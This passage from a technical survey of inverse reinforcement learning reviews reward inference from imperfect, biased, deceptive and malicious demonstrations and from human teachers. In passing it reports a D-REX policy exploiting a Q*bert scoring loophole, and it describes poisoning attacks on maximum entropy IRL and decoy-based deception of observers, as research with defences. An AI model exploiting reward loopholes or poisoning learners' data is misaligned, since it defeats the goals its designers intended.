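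PEMIRL's average of 11.0% doesn't show that it failed to infer tasks from demonstrations. It had access to the related environments but had to learn all the tasks within a fixed training budget, while MPG could spend its practice on one. Liu and Zhang also started most of the other methods from a policy that already copied the target demonstrations, which PEMIRL's design doesn't allow.

The other comparisons are more informative. The strongest competitor, a method that takes a demonstration as input and imitates it, averaged 40.7%. GAIL reached 35.9% and adversarial IRL trained on several tasks reached 26.1%. Liu and Zhang conclude that with so few demonstrations and so much variation, inferring a reliable reward is harder than copying a policy. Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues found the opposite in 2019, but their learner could practise in the environments of its training tasks, which may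 account for much of the difference.

Removing either part of MPG's reward lowered its success rate. Without demonstrations of related tasks, MPG did about as well in most environments as it did with the distance function alone, so nearly all of the discriminator's benefit came from those demonstrations. On block stacking, increasing the number of related tasks from two to four helped, but increasing it to eight didn't help further. With 200 demonstrations of the target task, MPG averaged 85% on five tasks, compared with 70% for three standard methods, though Liu and Zhang no longer claim a clear advantage there.

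The robot-arm experiments used 2,000 demonstrations from ten related tasks in addition to the handful from the target task. All came from the same simulated robot, and scripted programs produced them without mistakes. MPG's reward changes along with the policy during training, and Liu and Zhang state that it can't be used to train a new policy from scratch. It therefore lacks the property that made PEMIRL's reward useful in the shifted maze. Fu and colleagues noticed a milder form of this problem in 2017. Rewards from the end of adversarial training were hard to use for training a new policy because they had adapted to a policy that was already good. Mixing in behaviour from earlier in training only partly helped.

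### Prior knowledge from a language model

A large language model can replace related tasks as a source of prior knowledge. In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) learn a reward from five video demonstrations by having a language model write it as a short program. Software first tracks points on the gripper, the object and the target, so the program uses their relative positions instead of pixels. The language model then proposes and revises the program's structure, while a separate search tunes its numbers, such as how near the gripper must be to the object before it should close.

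The method produces a reusable reward. The researchers tested the method on eight simulated tasks and three real ones, in which a robot arm inserted a peg, opened a box and unscrewed a bulb. The same program worked without retraining when they changed the objects, their positions or the camera's viewpoint.

Unlike the rewards PEMIRL infers, however, the program serves only as the potential in a shaping term, and the robot also receives a reward of 1 from the environment when it succeeds. This kind of shaping can't change which behaviour is optimal, although a badly written program can slow the robot's training. The demonstrations therefore don't determine the goal, and someone has to supply a signal that indicates success.

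## Simulated tests with noisy, biased and malicious demonstrations

The programs that supplied demonstrations to PEMIRL and similar methods performed their tasks well. Other researchers have simulated demonstrators that perform badly by accident, out of habit or on purpose. Because these researchers know the true reward, they can measure how much each kind of flaw impairs learning.

### Ranking imperfect demonstrations

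A learner that matches feature totals can do no better than its average demonstration. Suppose an operator wants a robot to run as far as possible but only manages to demonstrate runs of 1, 2 and 3 metres. Maximum entropy IRL looks for a reward that produces runs averaging 2 metres. If the operator also ranks the three runs, the learner can infer that longer runs are better and aim for 10 metres.

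Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, built this idea into an algorithm called T-REX. A neural network assigns a reward $\hat r(s)$ to each state, and the learner treats each ranked pair as a Boltzmann choice between two demonstrations:

$$P(\tau_i\prec\tau_j)=\frac{e^{\sum_{s\in\tau_j}\hat r(s)}}{e^{\sum_{s\in\tau_i}\hat r(s)}+e^{\sum_{s\in\tau_j}\hat r(s)}}$$

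Here $\tau_i\prec\tau_j$ means that demonstration $\tau_j$ ranks higher. Training adjusts the network to make the given rankings as probable as possible. If each metre earns 1, for example, the 3-metre run ranks above the 1-metre run with probability $e^3/(e+e^3)$, or 88%. Any pair of unequally ranked demonstrations rules out the all-zero reward, which fits every demonstrator in Ng and Russell's formulation. The learner doesn't need to see the demonstrator's actions, and it solves only one planning problem, after inferring the reward.

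Twelve demonstrations form only 66 pairs, so T-REX trains on thousands of pairs of short clips cut from them. It labels the clip from the higher-ranked demonstration as better, which is sometimes wrong because a good demonstration can include stretches of bad play. For most of the Atari games, the researchers also chose clips so that the one from the better demonstration never started earlier than the one from the worse demonstration. This encourages rewards that rise as a game progresses, an assumption that doesn't come from the ranking.

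*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) removed the need for someone to supply the ranking. Its method, D-REX, first trains a policy to copy the demonstrator. It then replaces a growing share of the policy's actions with random ones and ranks the less noisy runs higher. If a robot covers less ground as the noise increases but waves its arm equally often at every noise level, the learned reward favors distance and gives no weight to waving. The method assumes that the demonstrator does better than chance and that more noise makes performance worse.

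Partly trained programs supplied the demonstrations in the main tests of T-REX and D-REX. T-REX had 12 demonstrations per Atari game, ranked by their true scores, and D-REX had 10 unranked ones. T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven of eight games. D-REX did so in eight of nine tasks, two of which used simulated robots and had a single demonstration each. The table gives the scores for six games.

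| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | Not tested | Not tested |

These figures come from the best of three training runs, so a typical run would score lower. A high score also doesn't prove that the learner inferred the right reward. In Q\*bert, the D-REX policy exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. Although its inferred reward predicted the true score poorly, the T-REX policy repeatedly tricked an enemy into jumping off the edge, which no demonstration had shown. In Pong, T-REX came to favor long, close games.

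T-REX doesn't need perfect rankings. On a simulated hopping robot, it tolerated errors in about 15% of pairs. When Brown and colleagues paid online workers to compare the Atari demonstrations, the majority judgement was right for 63% to 88% of pairs in each game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of eight games. On most robot tasks, it also worked about as well when the demonstrations were ranked by the order in which a program produced them while learning. A learner can therefore benefit from watching someone improve, without anyone judging the attempts.

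A smaller test used demonstrations from human novices, again ranked by true score. T-REX clearly beat the best demonstration in three of five games.

### When a learner can outperform its demonstrator

Brown and colleagues proved a condition under which the learner is certain to beat the demonstrations. Let $J^*$ be the largest total reward that any policy can earn and $J_D$ the average that the demonstrations earn, both measured by the true reward. The inferred reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose sizes add up to at most 1. The learner does better than the demonstrations if

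$$J^*-J_D\;>\;\Delta_\Phi+\frac{2\Delta_R}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\Delta_R$ is the largest error in the inferred reward in any state, and $\Delta_\Phi$ is the largest difference between the learner's feature totals and those of the best policy.

The right-hand side limits how far the learner can fall short of the best policy. A policy's value under the inferred reward can be off by at most $\Delta_R$ per step, which adds up to $\Delta_R/(1-\gamma)$ after discounting. The factor of two appears because this error can make the learner's policy look better than it is and the best policy look worse. The term $\Delta_\Phi$ accounts for imperfect planning. It isn't needed if the learner plans perfectly for the inferred reward, because no other policy then earns more of that reward.

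Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, so a policy can earn at most 10. If the inferred reward is wrong by at most 0.1 and the learner plans perfectly, it is certain to beat any demonstrator who falls short of the best policy by more than 2. Bad demonstrators are therefore easier to beat than good ones, provided the learner can still infer an accurate reward from them. The learner can't check whether the inferred reward is accurate enough without knowing the true reward. The accuracy requirement is also stricter than necessary, because halving every reward counts as an error even though it changes no decision.

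Rankings help by reducing $\Delta_R$, since each ranked pair excludes the rewards that would reverse it. If every pair cut the remaining set of weights at random, seven pairs would eliminate 99% of it. But real pairs overlap, and they give no information about behaviour outside the range they cover. For example, if an instructor ranks a drive at 30 km/h above one at 20 km/h, and that above one at 10 km/h, a learner may conclude that 200 km/h is better still.

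D-REX also cannot detect systematic mistakes, although it can correct random ones because the noise it adds imitates them. If a driver always brakes much too early, for example, random actions disrupt this habit along with everything the driver does well. Early braking is therefore most common in the highest-ranked runs, and the learner may infer that it is desirable.

Later work has relaxed the data requirements. *TROFI* (2025) applies T-REX to a fixed dataset in which only some demonstrations are ranked. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) instead infers how skilled different demonstrators are. It avoids D-REX's assumption that performance falls steadily as noise increases, which may not hold in more complex tasks.

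### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

If the learner knows who gave each demonstration, it can compare the demonstrators with one another. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, give each demonstrator $i$ two unknown quantities. The bias $b_i$ says how the reward that the demonstrator pursues differs from the true one, and the precision $\beta_i$ says how reliably the demonstrator pursues it:

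$$\pi_i(a|s)\;\propto\;e^{\beta_i Q_{\theta+b_i}(s,a)}$$

Here $\theta$ holds the weights of the shared, true reward, and $Q_{\theta+b_i}$ is the maximum entropy action value for the biased one. The method, IRLEED, looks for the $\theta$, $b_i$ and $\beta_i$ that make all the demonstrations most probable. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the shared weights is

$$\nabla_\theta L=\sum_i\beta_i\big(\tilde f_i-\bar f_i\big)$$

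where $\tilde f_i$ is the observed feature totals of demonstrator $i$ and $\bar f_i$ is the totals that the model predicts. This is the gradient of maximum entropy IRL, except that more precise demonstrators count for more.

The data alone can't separate the shared reward from the biases. Suppose two demonstrators with $\beta=1$ choose as if A were better than B by 0.5 and 1.5 units. The true advantage could be 1, with biases of −0.5 and 0.5, or 0, with biases of 0.5 and 1.5. In its practical form, IRLEED penalises large biases, which favours the first explanation. It therefore works well when people's biases cancel out. But if both demonstrators overrate A by 1 unit, the estimate will be too high by 1 unit.

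The first experiments suited this approach because the five simulated demonstrators, acting in a grid world, followed the assumed model exactly and had independent biases that averaged zero. Over 121 combinations of accuracy and precision, IRLEED's policy performed 30% better on average than maximum entropy IRL's. The gain was largest when the demonstrators were precise but inaccurate, which makes sense because a precise demonstrator repeats the same mistake.

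In two control tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, Beliaev and Pedarsani used three demonstrators who were both biased and erratic. On a scale where the best demonstrator scores 1, IRLEED scored 1.55 and 1.28. IQ-Learn, the IRL method it builds on, scored 0.97 and 0.68. When all the demonstrators balanced the pole well, the two methods did equally well.

Beliaev and Pedarsani also added recordings of human players to an expert program's demonstrations of two Atari games. This raised IRLEED's score from 768 to 910 in Space Invaders and from 8,049 to 9,336 in Q\*bert, but barely changed IQ-Learn's. The recordings had different colours and frame rates from the simulated games, and every method did badly when it learned from them alone. The test shows that IRLEED can benefit somewhat from a poorly matched source, but not that it can identify human biases. Outside the grid world,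 the researchers measured only how well the policies performed, not whether the inferred rewards were right. They also give no guarantee that IRLEED recovers a better reward than ordinary IRL.

### Learning a bias that demonstrators share

A shared bias requires a different approach. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the demonstrator's way of planning from data. As the behavioural model, they trained a neural network that takes a map and a reward and outputs a policy. Once the network predicts the demonstrator well, the learner can hold it fixed and search for the reward that best explains the demonstrator's behaviour on a new map.

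Because many combinations of planner and reward fit the same behaviour, Shah and colleagues had to add an assumption. In one version, they gave the learner the demonstrator's reward on some maps and trained the network on those maps. In the other, they assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal. They first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

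With simulated demonstrators, learning the planner led to better rewards than assuming the wrong bias did. However, a neural network only approximates a planner, and using one in place of an exact planner reduced accuracy by more than learning the bias improved it.

Chan and colleagues showed in simulations that a wrong model of a demonstrator's bias can do a lot of harm. They also found that a learner may be better off ignoring a biased demonstrator than treating the bias as random error. When the learner modeled the bias correctly, though, some irrational demonstrators revealed more about their reward than a perfectly rational one could.

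For example, suppose a nearby café is worth 1 and a better one, two steps further, is worth either 2 or 10. The person's considered preferences have a discount factor of 0.9 per step, but they might act impatiently, with a factor of 0.5.

| Worth of the better café | Value to a patient person | Patient person goes to | Value to an impatient person | Impatient person goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
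| 2 | 1.62 | Better café | 0.5 | Nearby café |
| 10 | 8.1 | Better café | 2.5 | Better café |

The patient person makes the same choice in both cases, so the learner gains no information from it. The impatient person's choice shows which of the two values is right. But if the learner mistakes an impatient person for a patient one, it will conclude from a visit to the nearby café that the better café is worth less than 1.23 and recommend the wrong one.

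A bias such as impatience helps when it makes behaviour change at a point where the learner is uncertain, which isn't always the case. A patient person's choice shows whether the better café is worth more than 1.23, and an impatient person's choice shows whether it is worth more than 4. If the possible values were 1 and 2, the patient person's choice would be more informative, because only 1.23 lies between them.

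### Demonstrators who protect their reward

Some demonstrators don't want the learner to succeed. For example, rangers might want to hide their reward function from poachers who are watching their patrols. In *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) compare ways for a demonstrator to hide its reward function while still earning a required minimum reward.

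One existing method is to act as randomly as the minimum allows. Chirra and colleagues prove that this fails against a maximum entropy learner that observes the whole policy. The most random policy that still earns the minimum is the one a maximum entropy demonstrator would follow if its reward were a positive multiple of the true one. The learner therefore gets the scale of the reward wrong but ranks all policies correctly, as it does when it assumes the wrong $\beta$.

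Their alternative is to give the observer false information. The demonstrator pursues a decoy reward that leads it away from its best behaviour, while still meeting the same minimum. Suppose it can choose A, B or C, worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and must earn at least 0.6 on average. The decoy rewards only C.

| Option | True reward | Chosen by a randomising demonstrator | Chosen by a demonstrator with a decoy |
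|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 44% | 60% |
| B | 0.5 | 32% | 0% |
| C | 0 | 24% | 40% |

Both demonstrators earn 0.6. The first reveals the correct order of all three options, while the second makes C look better than B. If the minimum were below 0.5, the second could choose C more often than A and mislead the learner about the best option too.

Chirra and colleagues tested this in simulated grids, random decision problems and a network security task. From only 10 demonstrations by a randomising demonstrator, the learner inferred a reward whose best policy earned almost as much as the optimal policy, even when the required minimum was low. The decoy protected the reward much better.

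The decoy had a smaller advantage over another existing method, which adds noise to the demonstrator's estimates of how good each action is. In three environments where the learner knew exactly how often the demonstrator visited each state, the average correlation between inferred and true rewards was 0.30, 0.03 and 0.05 with the better of two decoys, and 0.31, 0.09 and 0.11 with added noise. The other decoy hid the rewards less well than noise did, with higher correlations in all three. The main benefit of the decoy is that the demonstrator can set a minimum reward in advance, whereas the reward lost by adding noise is hard to predict.

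The researchers also tested observers who knew about the deception. These observers divided the places the demonstrator visited into clusters and inferred a reward from one cluster, either a random one or the one where the demonstrator spent the most time. They did worse than observers who used ordinary IRL. Neither strategy modelled the demonstrator's reasons for choosing a particular decoy, so the experiment doesn't show how well a more sophisticated observer would do.

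### Malicious demonstrations in a shared dataset

A learner that collects demonstrations from people it can't vet may encounter a malicious demonstrator who wants it to adopt a harmful reward. In the University of Waterloo thesis *Vulnerabilities in Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Demonstrations*, Alipanah (2025) measured the damage in two small grid worlds.

Each dataset contained 1,000 demonstrations from a competent expert and an attacker, and Alipanah varied the attacker's share from 0% to 100%. The attacker tried to minimize the final policy's true reward, but had to keep its average feature totals within a set distance of the expert's to avoid looking suspicious. For comparison, Alipanah replaced the malicious demonstrations with random ones within the same distance. Maximum entropy IRL inferred a reward from each dataset, and a new policy was trained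 on that reward. The score was the true reward this policy earned, averaged over at least 24 repetitions.

In the first environment, CliffWorld, the agent had 10 steps to reach a goal near a cliff and lost 10 points for stepping off. Making 10% of the demonstrations malicious hurt the policy far more than making 10% random, and about as much as making 50% random. Many of the malicious demonstrations went close to the cliff or over it, which made the edge look safer than it was.

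A simple calculation helps to explain this. If the final policy matches the average feature totals of the dataset, as the theory of maximum entropy IRL predicts, its true value is

$$V=(1-p)\,V_E+p\,V_M$$

where $p$ is the share of malicious demonstrations, $V_E$ is what the expert's demonstrations earn, and $V_M$ is what the malicious ones earn. Suppose these are 10 and −20. A 10% share then lowers the result from 10 to 7. Random demonstrations that earn 4 would have to make up half of the dataset to do the same damage. The attack is powerful because each malicious demonstration is much worse than a random one, and the learner gives them all equal weight.

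The formula also implies that if the malicious feature totals are within a distance $d$ of the expert's, the loss is at most $p\,d\,\lVert w\rVert$, where $w$ holds the true reward weights. An attacker that has to stay close to the expert therefore can't do much harm without contributing a large share of the data. The formula is only approximate for these experiments, because Alipanah trained the final policies to maximise the inferred reward rather than to match feature totals. Even so, performance often fell roughly linearly as the malicious share or the allowed distance increased.

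The second environment, Four Rooms, was larger. The agent had 50 steps to reach a goal and lost only 3 points for landing on a dangerous square. Performance held up well except when the share of malicious demonstrations and the allowed distance were both near their maximum. Malicious demonstrations still did more harm than random ones, but the difference was smaller. Alipanah suggests that the larger space, longer time limit and milder penalties all helped. The experiment can't separate their effects, because the environments differed in all three.

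Alipanah's attacker knew the true reward, the transition probabilities and the expert's behaviour, which is more than most real attackers would know. Alipanah tested only maximum entropy IRL, so other methods may be more or less vulnerable.

### Detecting suspicious demonstrations

One defence is to remove malicious demonstrations before inferring a reward. Alipanah trained a neural network to compress each demonstration into a short list of numbers and checked whether the expert's and the attacker's demonstrations formed separate groups. The groups were clearly separate in Four Rooms but overlapped in CliffWorld, so detection was less reliable in the environment where the attack did more damage.

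This test was preliminary. Alipanah inspected the groups by eye, didn't measure a detection rate, and didn't check whether removing the suspicious demonstrations would restore the learner's performance. Some of the malicious demonstrations were also allowed to differ from the expert's ten times as much as any in the attack experiments, which would make them easier to spot.

*Divide and Repair* (Dasgupta, 2023) tested a more complete defence in a simulated spacecraft landing task, although its learner copied actions and didn't infer a reward. The attacker altered 30% to 90% of the demonstrations, and 30% to 90% of the actions in each. Altering 30% of the demonstrations had little effect, but the learner's median reward dropped steeply when 60% or more were altered. These attacks needed a much larger share of the data than Alipanah's, perhaps because they were cruder. Most of them just replaced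 a run of consecutive actions.

Dasgupta's defence splits each demonstration into parts and compares each part with demonstrations known to be genuine. It measures how often the two visit the same states and take the same actions, and how far apart their paths are. A classifier then decides whether to keep the part, so the defence can save the good parts of a partly altered demonstration. It also keeps an unusual part that earns enough reward, because an honest demonstrator may have found a new way to do the task.

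Dasgupta reports that the defence identified altered parts and prevented the loss of performance. But the defence can't transfer directly to IRL, because it uses the true reward both to train the classifier and to avoid rejecting unusual demonstrations. An IRL learner would have to rely on its trusted demonstrations alone, so it might reject honest but unusual behaviour.

### Training against a set of candidate rewards

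The learner can also avoid relying on a single inferred reward. Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep every reward under which the demonstrations are good, but not necessarily optimal. From this set $\mathcal R$, their method, PAGAR, looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret:

$$\min_\pi\ \max_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big[\max_{\pi'}U_r(\pi')-U_r(\pi)\Big]$$

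where $U_r(\pi)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns under $r$. Suppose two candidate rewards fit the demonstrations. Route X is worth 10 under the first and 0 under the second, route Z is worth 0 and 10, and route Y is worth 8 under both. A learner that commits to the wrong candidate loses 10. PAGAR picks Y, which loses only 2 in either case.

PAGAR finds such a policy in larger problems by training two policies and a reward together. One policy learns to maximize the current reward. PAGAR then changes the reward, within the set, to widen the gap between that policy and the learner's own, and trains the learner's policy to close the gap.

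Zhou and Li tested PAGAR in simulated mazes where the agent could see only a small area in front of it. With either 1 or 10 demonstrations, it learned good policies with less practice than the standard methods it built on. It also did better when the learner practised in three mazes that differed from the one in the demonstrations. In four tasks with simulated walking robots, it roughly matched an existing method with less practice. When the learner could use only a fixed dataset, adding PAGAR to another method raised the average score in three of the four tasks and left the fourth unchanged.

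The main experiments show that PAGAR copes with scarce data and changed environments, but none included malicious demonstrations, so they do not show that it resists an attack. The example where 10% of the demonstrations are malicious gives some reason to expect that it would. The dataset as a whole earns 7 under the true reward. If the expert is optimal, that is 3 less than the best possible, so a learner that tolerates a shortfall of 3 keeps the true reward in its set. By contrast, when a learner intersects the feasible sets of several demonstrators, a single attacker it believes to be reliable can exclude the true reward.

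The protection depends on choosing the right tolerance. The attack removes the true reward from the set if the tolerance is too small, but if it is too large, the set contains so many conflicting rewards that no policy does well under all of them. Zhou and Li suggest starting with a strict tolerance and adjusting it according to how well the learned policy performs, so a user must be able to tell good performance from bad to know when to stop.

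## Experiments with people who teach or steer a learner

The simulated teachers in cooperative IRL knew exactly how the learner would interpret each action, but a person who wants to teach has to guess. Experiments with people test whether they behave differently when someone will learn from them, and whether a learner benefits from assuming that they do.

### Showing a task and doing it

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus doing*, modelled a teacher who considers how an observer would interpret each possible path. The observer uses Bayesian IRL, assumes a Boltzmann demonstrator who is simply doing the task, and starts with all rewards equally likely. Write $P_{\text{obs}}(R|j)$ for the observer's belief in reward $R$ after seeing path $j$. The teacher knows the true reward and favours paths that make the observer believe in it:

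$$P_{\text{show}}(j|R)=\frac{P_{\text{obs}}(R|j)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{j'}P_{\text{obs}}(R|j')^{\alpha}}$$

At $\alpha=0$ the teacher picks a path at random, and as $\alpha$ grows it settles on the most informative one.

Suppose a demonstrator starts in the middle of the bottom row of a grid three squares wide and two high, with possible goals in the two top corners. Two equally short paths lead to the left corner. Going up first would also make sense for someone heading to the right corner, so going left first shows the goal more clearly. The table uses illustrative probabilities and $\alpha=10$.

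| Path to the left corner | Taken by a doer who wants the left corner | Taken by a doer who wants the right corner | Observer's belief in the left corner | Taken by a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then up | 45% | 2% | 96% | 77% |
| Up, then left | 45% | 8% | 85% | 23% |

Ho and colleagues prove that a teacher in this grid is more likely to take the clearer path, even though both paths end at the goal.

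The researchers tested the prediction on 60 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed data from 59. Each person moved a marker around a grid with three possible goals and knew which one was real. The researchers paid one group for reaching the real goal. They told the other group to show a partner where it was, and said that their bonus would depend on how well the partner did.

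For two of the goals, one direction of approach was more informative. The showing group used the more informative direction in 1.82 of 3 trials on average, and the doing group in 1.05. People trying to teach still took the less informative approach about 40% of the time. For the third goal, the model predicted no difference, but the showing group swerved more often, perhaps to signal that they were heading straight for a diagonal target.

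The second experiment used a more complex reward and had another 60 recruits, 58 of whom were included in the analysis. A yellow goal tile was worth 10 points and white tiles were worth nothing. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), giving eight possible combinations. Every participant played one round with each combination, knowing which colours were safe. The showing group also knew that another person would watch their path, apply the lesson to a different grid and add to their bonus.

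| Average per round | Doing | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits to coloured tiles, after the first | 82% | 87% |
| Number of times a square was revisited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

The showing group walked over several safe colours when one would have been enough, and went back and forth across the boundaries between them. (The reported test statistic for revisits is only about half of what the printed averages and standard errors imply, but the difference is significant either way.) The two groups earned about the same number of points because extra steps over safe tiles didn't lower the score. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much people would give up to teach.

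Ho and colleagues then gave the paths to maximum likelihood IRL, a standard algorithm that assumes a literal demonstrator. It recovered the tile values more accurately from the showing group's paths than from the doing group's. So a learner can benefit from teaching without modelling it, as in Malik and colleagues' simulated kitchen, where the human's behaviour mattered more than the robot's assumptions about that behaviour.

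### Two ways of being wrong about a teacher

A learner that models teaching could in principle learn more, but it might be wrong about whether a particular person is teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it is worse to assume wrongly that a person is teaching or to miss that they are.

In their example, a robot watches someone walk and has to work out whether walking on the grass is acceptable. It knows that the pavement is fine. If the grass is acceptable, a literal person is equally likely to use either, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is. Suppose both possibilities are equally likely at first and the person takes the pavement. A robot that assumes literal behaviour then gives "acceptable" a probability of one third, and a robot that assumes teaching rules it out. The table gives the average squared gap between this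 probability and the truth, which is 1 or 0, for each pairing.

| Person | Robot assumes | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Teaching | 0 |
| Teacher | Literal behaviour | 0.06 |
| Literal | Literal behaviour | 0.17 |
| Literal | Teaching | 0.25 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the order is the same in every game where the person and the robot share a payoff $U$. Write $U_{TL}$ for the payoff when the person teaches and the robot assumes literal behaviour, and name the other pairings in the same way, with the person's letter first. The robot always plays the best response to the behaviour it assumes. The teacher does at least as well as a literal person when the robot assumes literal behaviour. Then

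$$U_{TT}\ge U_{TL}\ge U_{LL}\ge U_{LT}$$

The first inequality holds because a robot that assumes teaching is the best response to a teacher. The second holds because the teacher does at least as well as a literal person when the robot assumes literal behaviour, and the third because that robot is the best response to a literal person. The teacher only has to meet the condition behind the second inequality and doesn't have to be rational, but the robot must compute its best responses exactly.

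The better assumption depends on what share of people teach, as well as on which mismatch is worse. In the grass example, the two robots do equally well on average if 60% of people are teachers. Above that share, the robot that assumes teaching does better.

### When people try to teach

Milli and Dragan checked the ranking against the paths from the coloured-tile experiment. Their model of teaching came from a later paper. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, had replaced the 2016 model with one in which the teacher also cares about points. At each step, the teacher earns

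$$\text{points}+\kappa\,(b_{\text{after}}-b_{\text{before}})$$

where $b_{\text{before}}$ and $b_{\text{after}}$ are the probabilities that a literal-minded observer gives to the true reward before and after the step, and $\kappa$ is the weight on teaching. The teacher follows a Boltzmann policy for this combined reward. One learner assumed this model and the other assumed literal behaviour. Milli and Dragan counted an inference as correct if the learner's most probable reward, out of the eight, was the true one.

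The learner that assumed teaching did badly with people who were just doing the task. As the theorem predicts, it did significantly worse than the learner that assumed literal behaviour did with people who were trying to teach. Surprisingly, the literal learner was also slightly more accurate than the teaching learner when people were trying to teach. That difference wasn't statistically significant, so the safest conclusion is that modelling the teaching brought no benefit on data that should have suited it. When programs that followed the two models exactly replaced the people, the learner that assumed teaching did better, so the problem was how real teachers differed from the model.

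One difference is that some people in the showing group weren't teaching much. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of people in the doing group, but the teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those in the showing group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70% of people taught and the rest acted literally, the accuracy of the learner that assumed teaching fell by ten percentage points, to 90%, while the other learner's accuracy hardly changed.

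They also tried a model in which each person switches between the two policies from step to step, following the teaching policy with probability $\alpha$. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the one in the 2016 model.) The best single value for everyone was 0.5, where the learner that assumed people were teaching was still 97% accurate. With a separate value for each person, its accuracy dropped to 90% again. Many of these individual values were near 0 or 1, so an average hides the division between people who mostly followed one policy and people who mostly followed the other.

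This explains only part of the result. At 90%, the learner that assumes teaching would still do better than the other learner, as it would in the grass example with 70% teachers, but with the real paths it didn't. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also deviate from the model in ways nobody has identified, and that the literal assumption is more robust to these deviations. The model's settings may also have contributed. Ho and colleagues had chosen them so that simulated paths would look broadly like human ones, and different settings might have produced a less brittle learner.

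### Predicting behaviour better and inferring rewards worse

Milli and Dragan found that giving the learner a more accurate model of people didn't improve its inferences. They used the step-by-step mixture, which had predicted the showing group's paths far better than either pure model did, even with $\alpha$ at 0.01 or 0.99. The mixture probably predicts better because the fit multiplies together the probabilities of all the actions in a path. A single action to which a pure model assigns almost zero probability ruins that model's fit, and adding a small share of the other model prevents this.

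A constructed example shows that a better predictor can be a worse guide to the reward. Suppose a person wants either tea or coffee, and the learner sees them pick up a teapot, a cup or a coffee tin. There are nine observations and two candidate models.

| What the person wants | | Teapot | Cup | Coffee tin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | Times observed | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| | First model | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
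| | Second model | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Coffee | Times observed | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| | First model | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| | Second model | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The probability of all nine observations is $(2/3)^6(1/3)^3\approx0.0033$ under the first model and $(2/3)^4(1/3)^5\approx0.0008$ under the second, so the observed behaviour is four times as likely under the first.

Now suppose the learner has to infer what the person wanted, and treats tea and coffee as equally likely beforehand. Teapots and tins give the answer away under both models, so only the three cups matter. Under the first model a cup is uninformative, and the probability the learner assigns to the three correct answers together is $(1/2)^3=1/8$, or 0.125. Under the second model a cup suggests coffee with probability 2/3. One of the cups belonged to a tea drinker and two to coffee drinkers, so the corresponding figure is $\frac13\times\left(\frac23\right)^2=\frac4{27}$,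 or about 0.148. The second model wins. (The paper prints the last exponent as 3, which would give 0.099 and reverse the conclusion, but the table of probabilities implies 2.)

The first model matches the observed frequencies exactly but loses because the learner's prior is wrong. The learner assumes that coffee is the goal in half of the cases, but it was the goal in six of the nine, and the second model's exaggerated link between cups and coffee happens to make up for this error. With prior probabilities of 1/3 for tea and 2/3 for coffee, the first model scores 0.148 and the second 0.128. When a learner has several wrong assumptions, correcting just one of them can make it perform worse.

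The prior can't be the cause in the coloured-tile experiment, because all eight rewards came up equally often, as the learner assumed. The mixture may have predicted better there because it captured habits that people show under every reward, such as how much they wander, which carry no information about the tiles. None of this contradicts Hong and colleagues' theorem, which guarantees an accurate reward only when the model predicts behaviour almost perfectly. The theorem doesn't guarantee that every improvement in prediction makes the inferred reward more accurate.

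### Human observers

People who watched the same paths coped better with the assumption of teaching than Milli and Dragan's algorithm did. Ho and colleagues showed each observer one of the 464 paths from the coloured-tile experiment and asked which colours were safe. They told some observers that the person on screen was trying to show them the safe colours, regardless of which group the path came from.

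Paths from the showing group multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.5, and the message about teaching multiplied them by 1.14. If observers were otherwise right 80% of the time, these factors would bring them to about 86% and 82%. On a scale from 0 to 100, the showing group's paths increased confidence by 3.3 points and the message increased it by 3.6. Believing that someone was teaching therefore raised observers' confidence about as much as real teaching did, but raised their accuracy much less.

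The benefit of the message didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of path, so there was no sign that it misled people watching a literal demonstrator. This may be because human observers adjust their interpretation to what they see, or because they judged each colour separately, while the algorithm had to get all three right at once.

In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) added a task in which 80 people crossed a grid with green tiles that could make them jump over the next square. The jumps worked three times in four on some rounds and one time in four on others. People lost 10 points if they landed on a red square. Those who had to show a partner how well the jumps worked jumped more often, and a larger share of their jumps risked landing on red. Someone who tries to jump over a red square loses 2.5 points on average if the jumps are reliable and 7.5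 if they aren't, so trying it suggests that the jumps are reliable. An observer can infer this only by thinking about what the demonstrator expects, and a model of teachers who ignored this inference didn't predict the extra risks. Unlike in the coloured-tile task, people who were teaching took actions that could lose them points.

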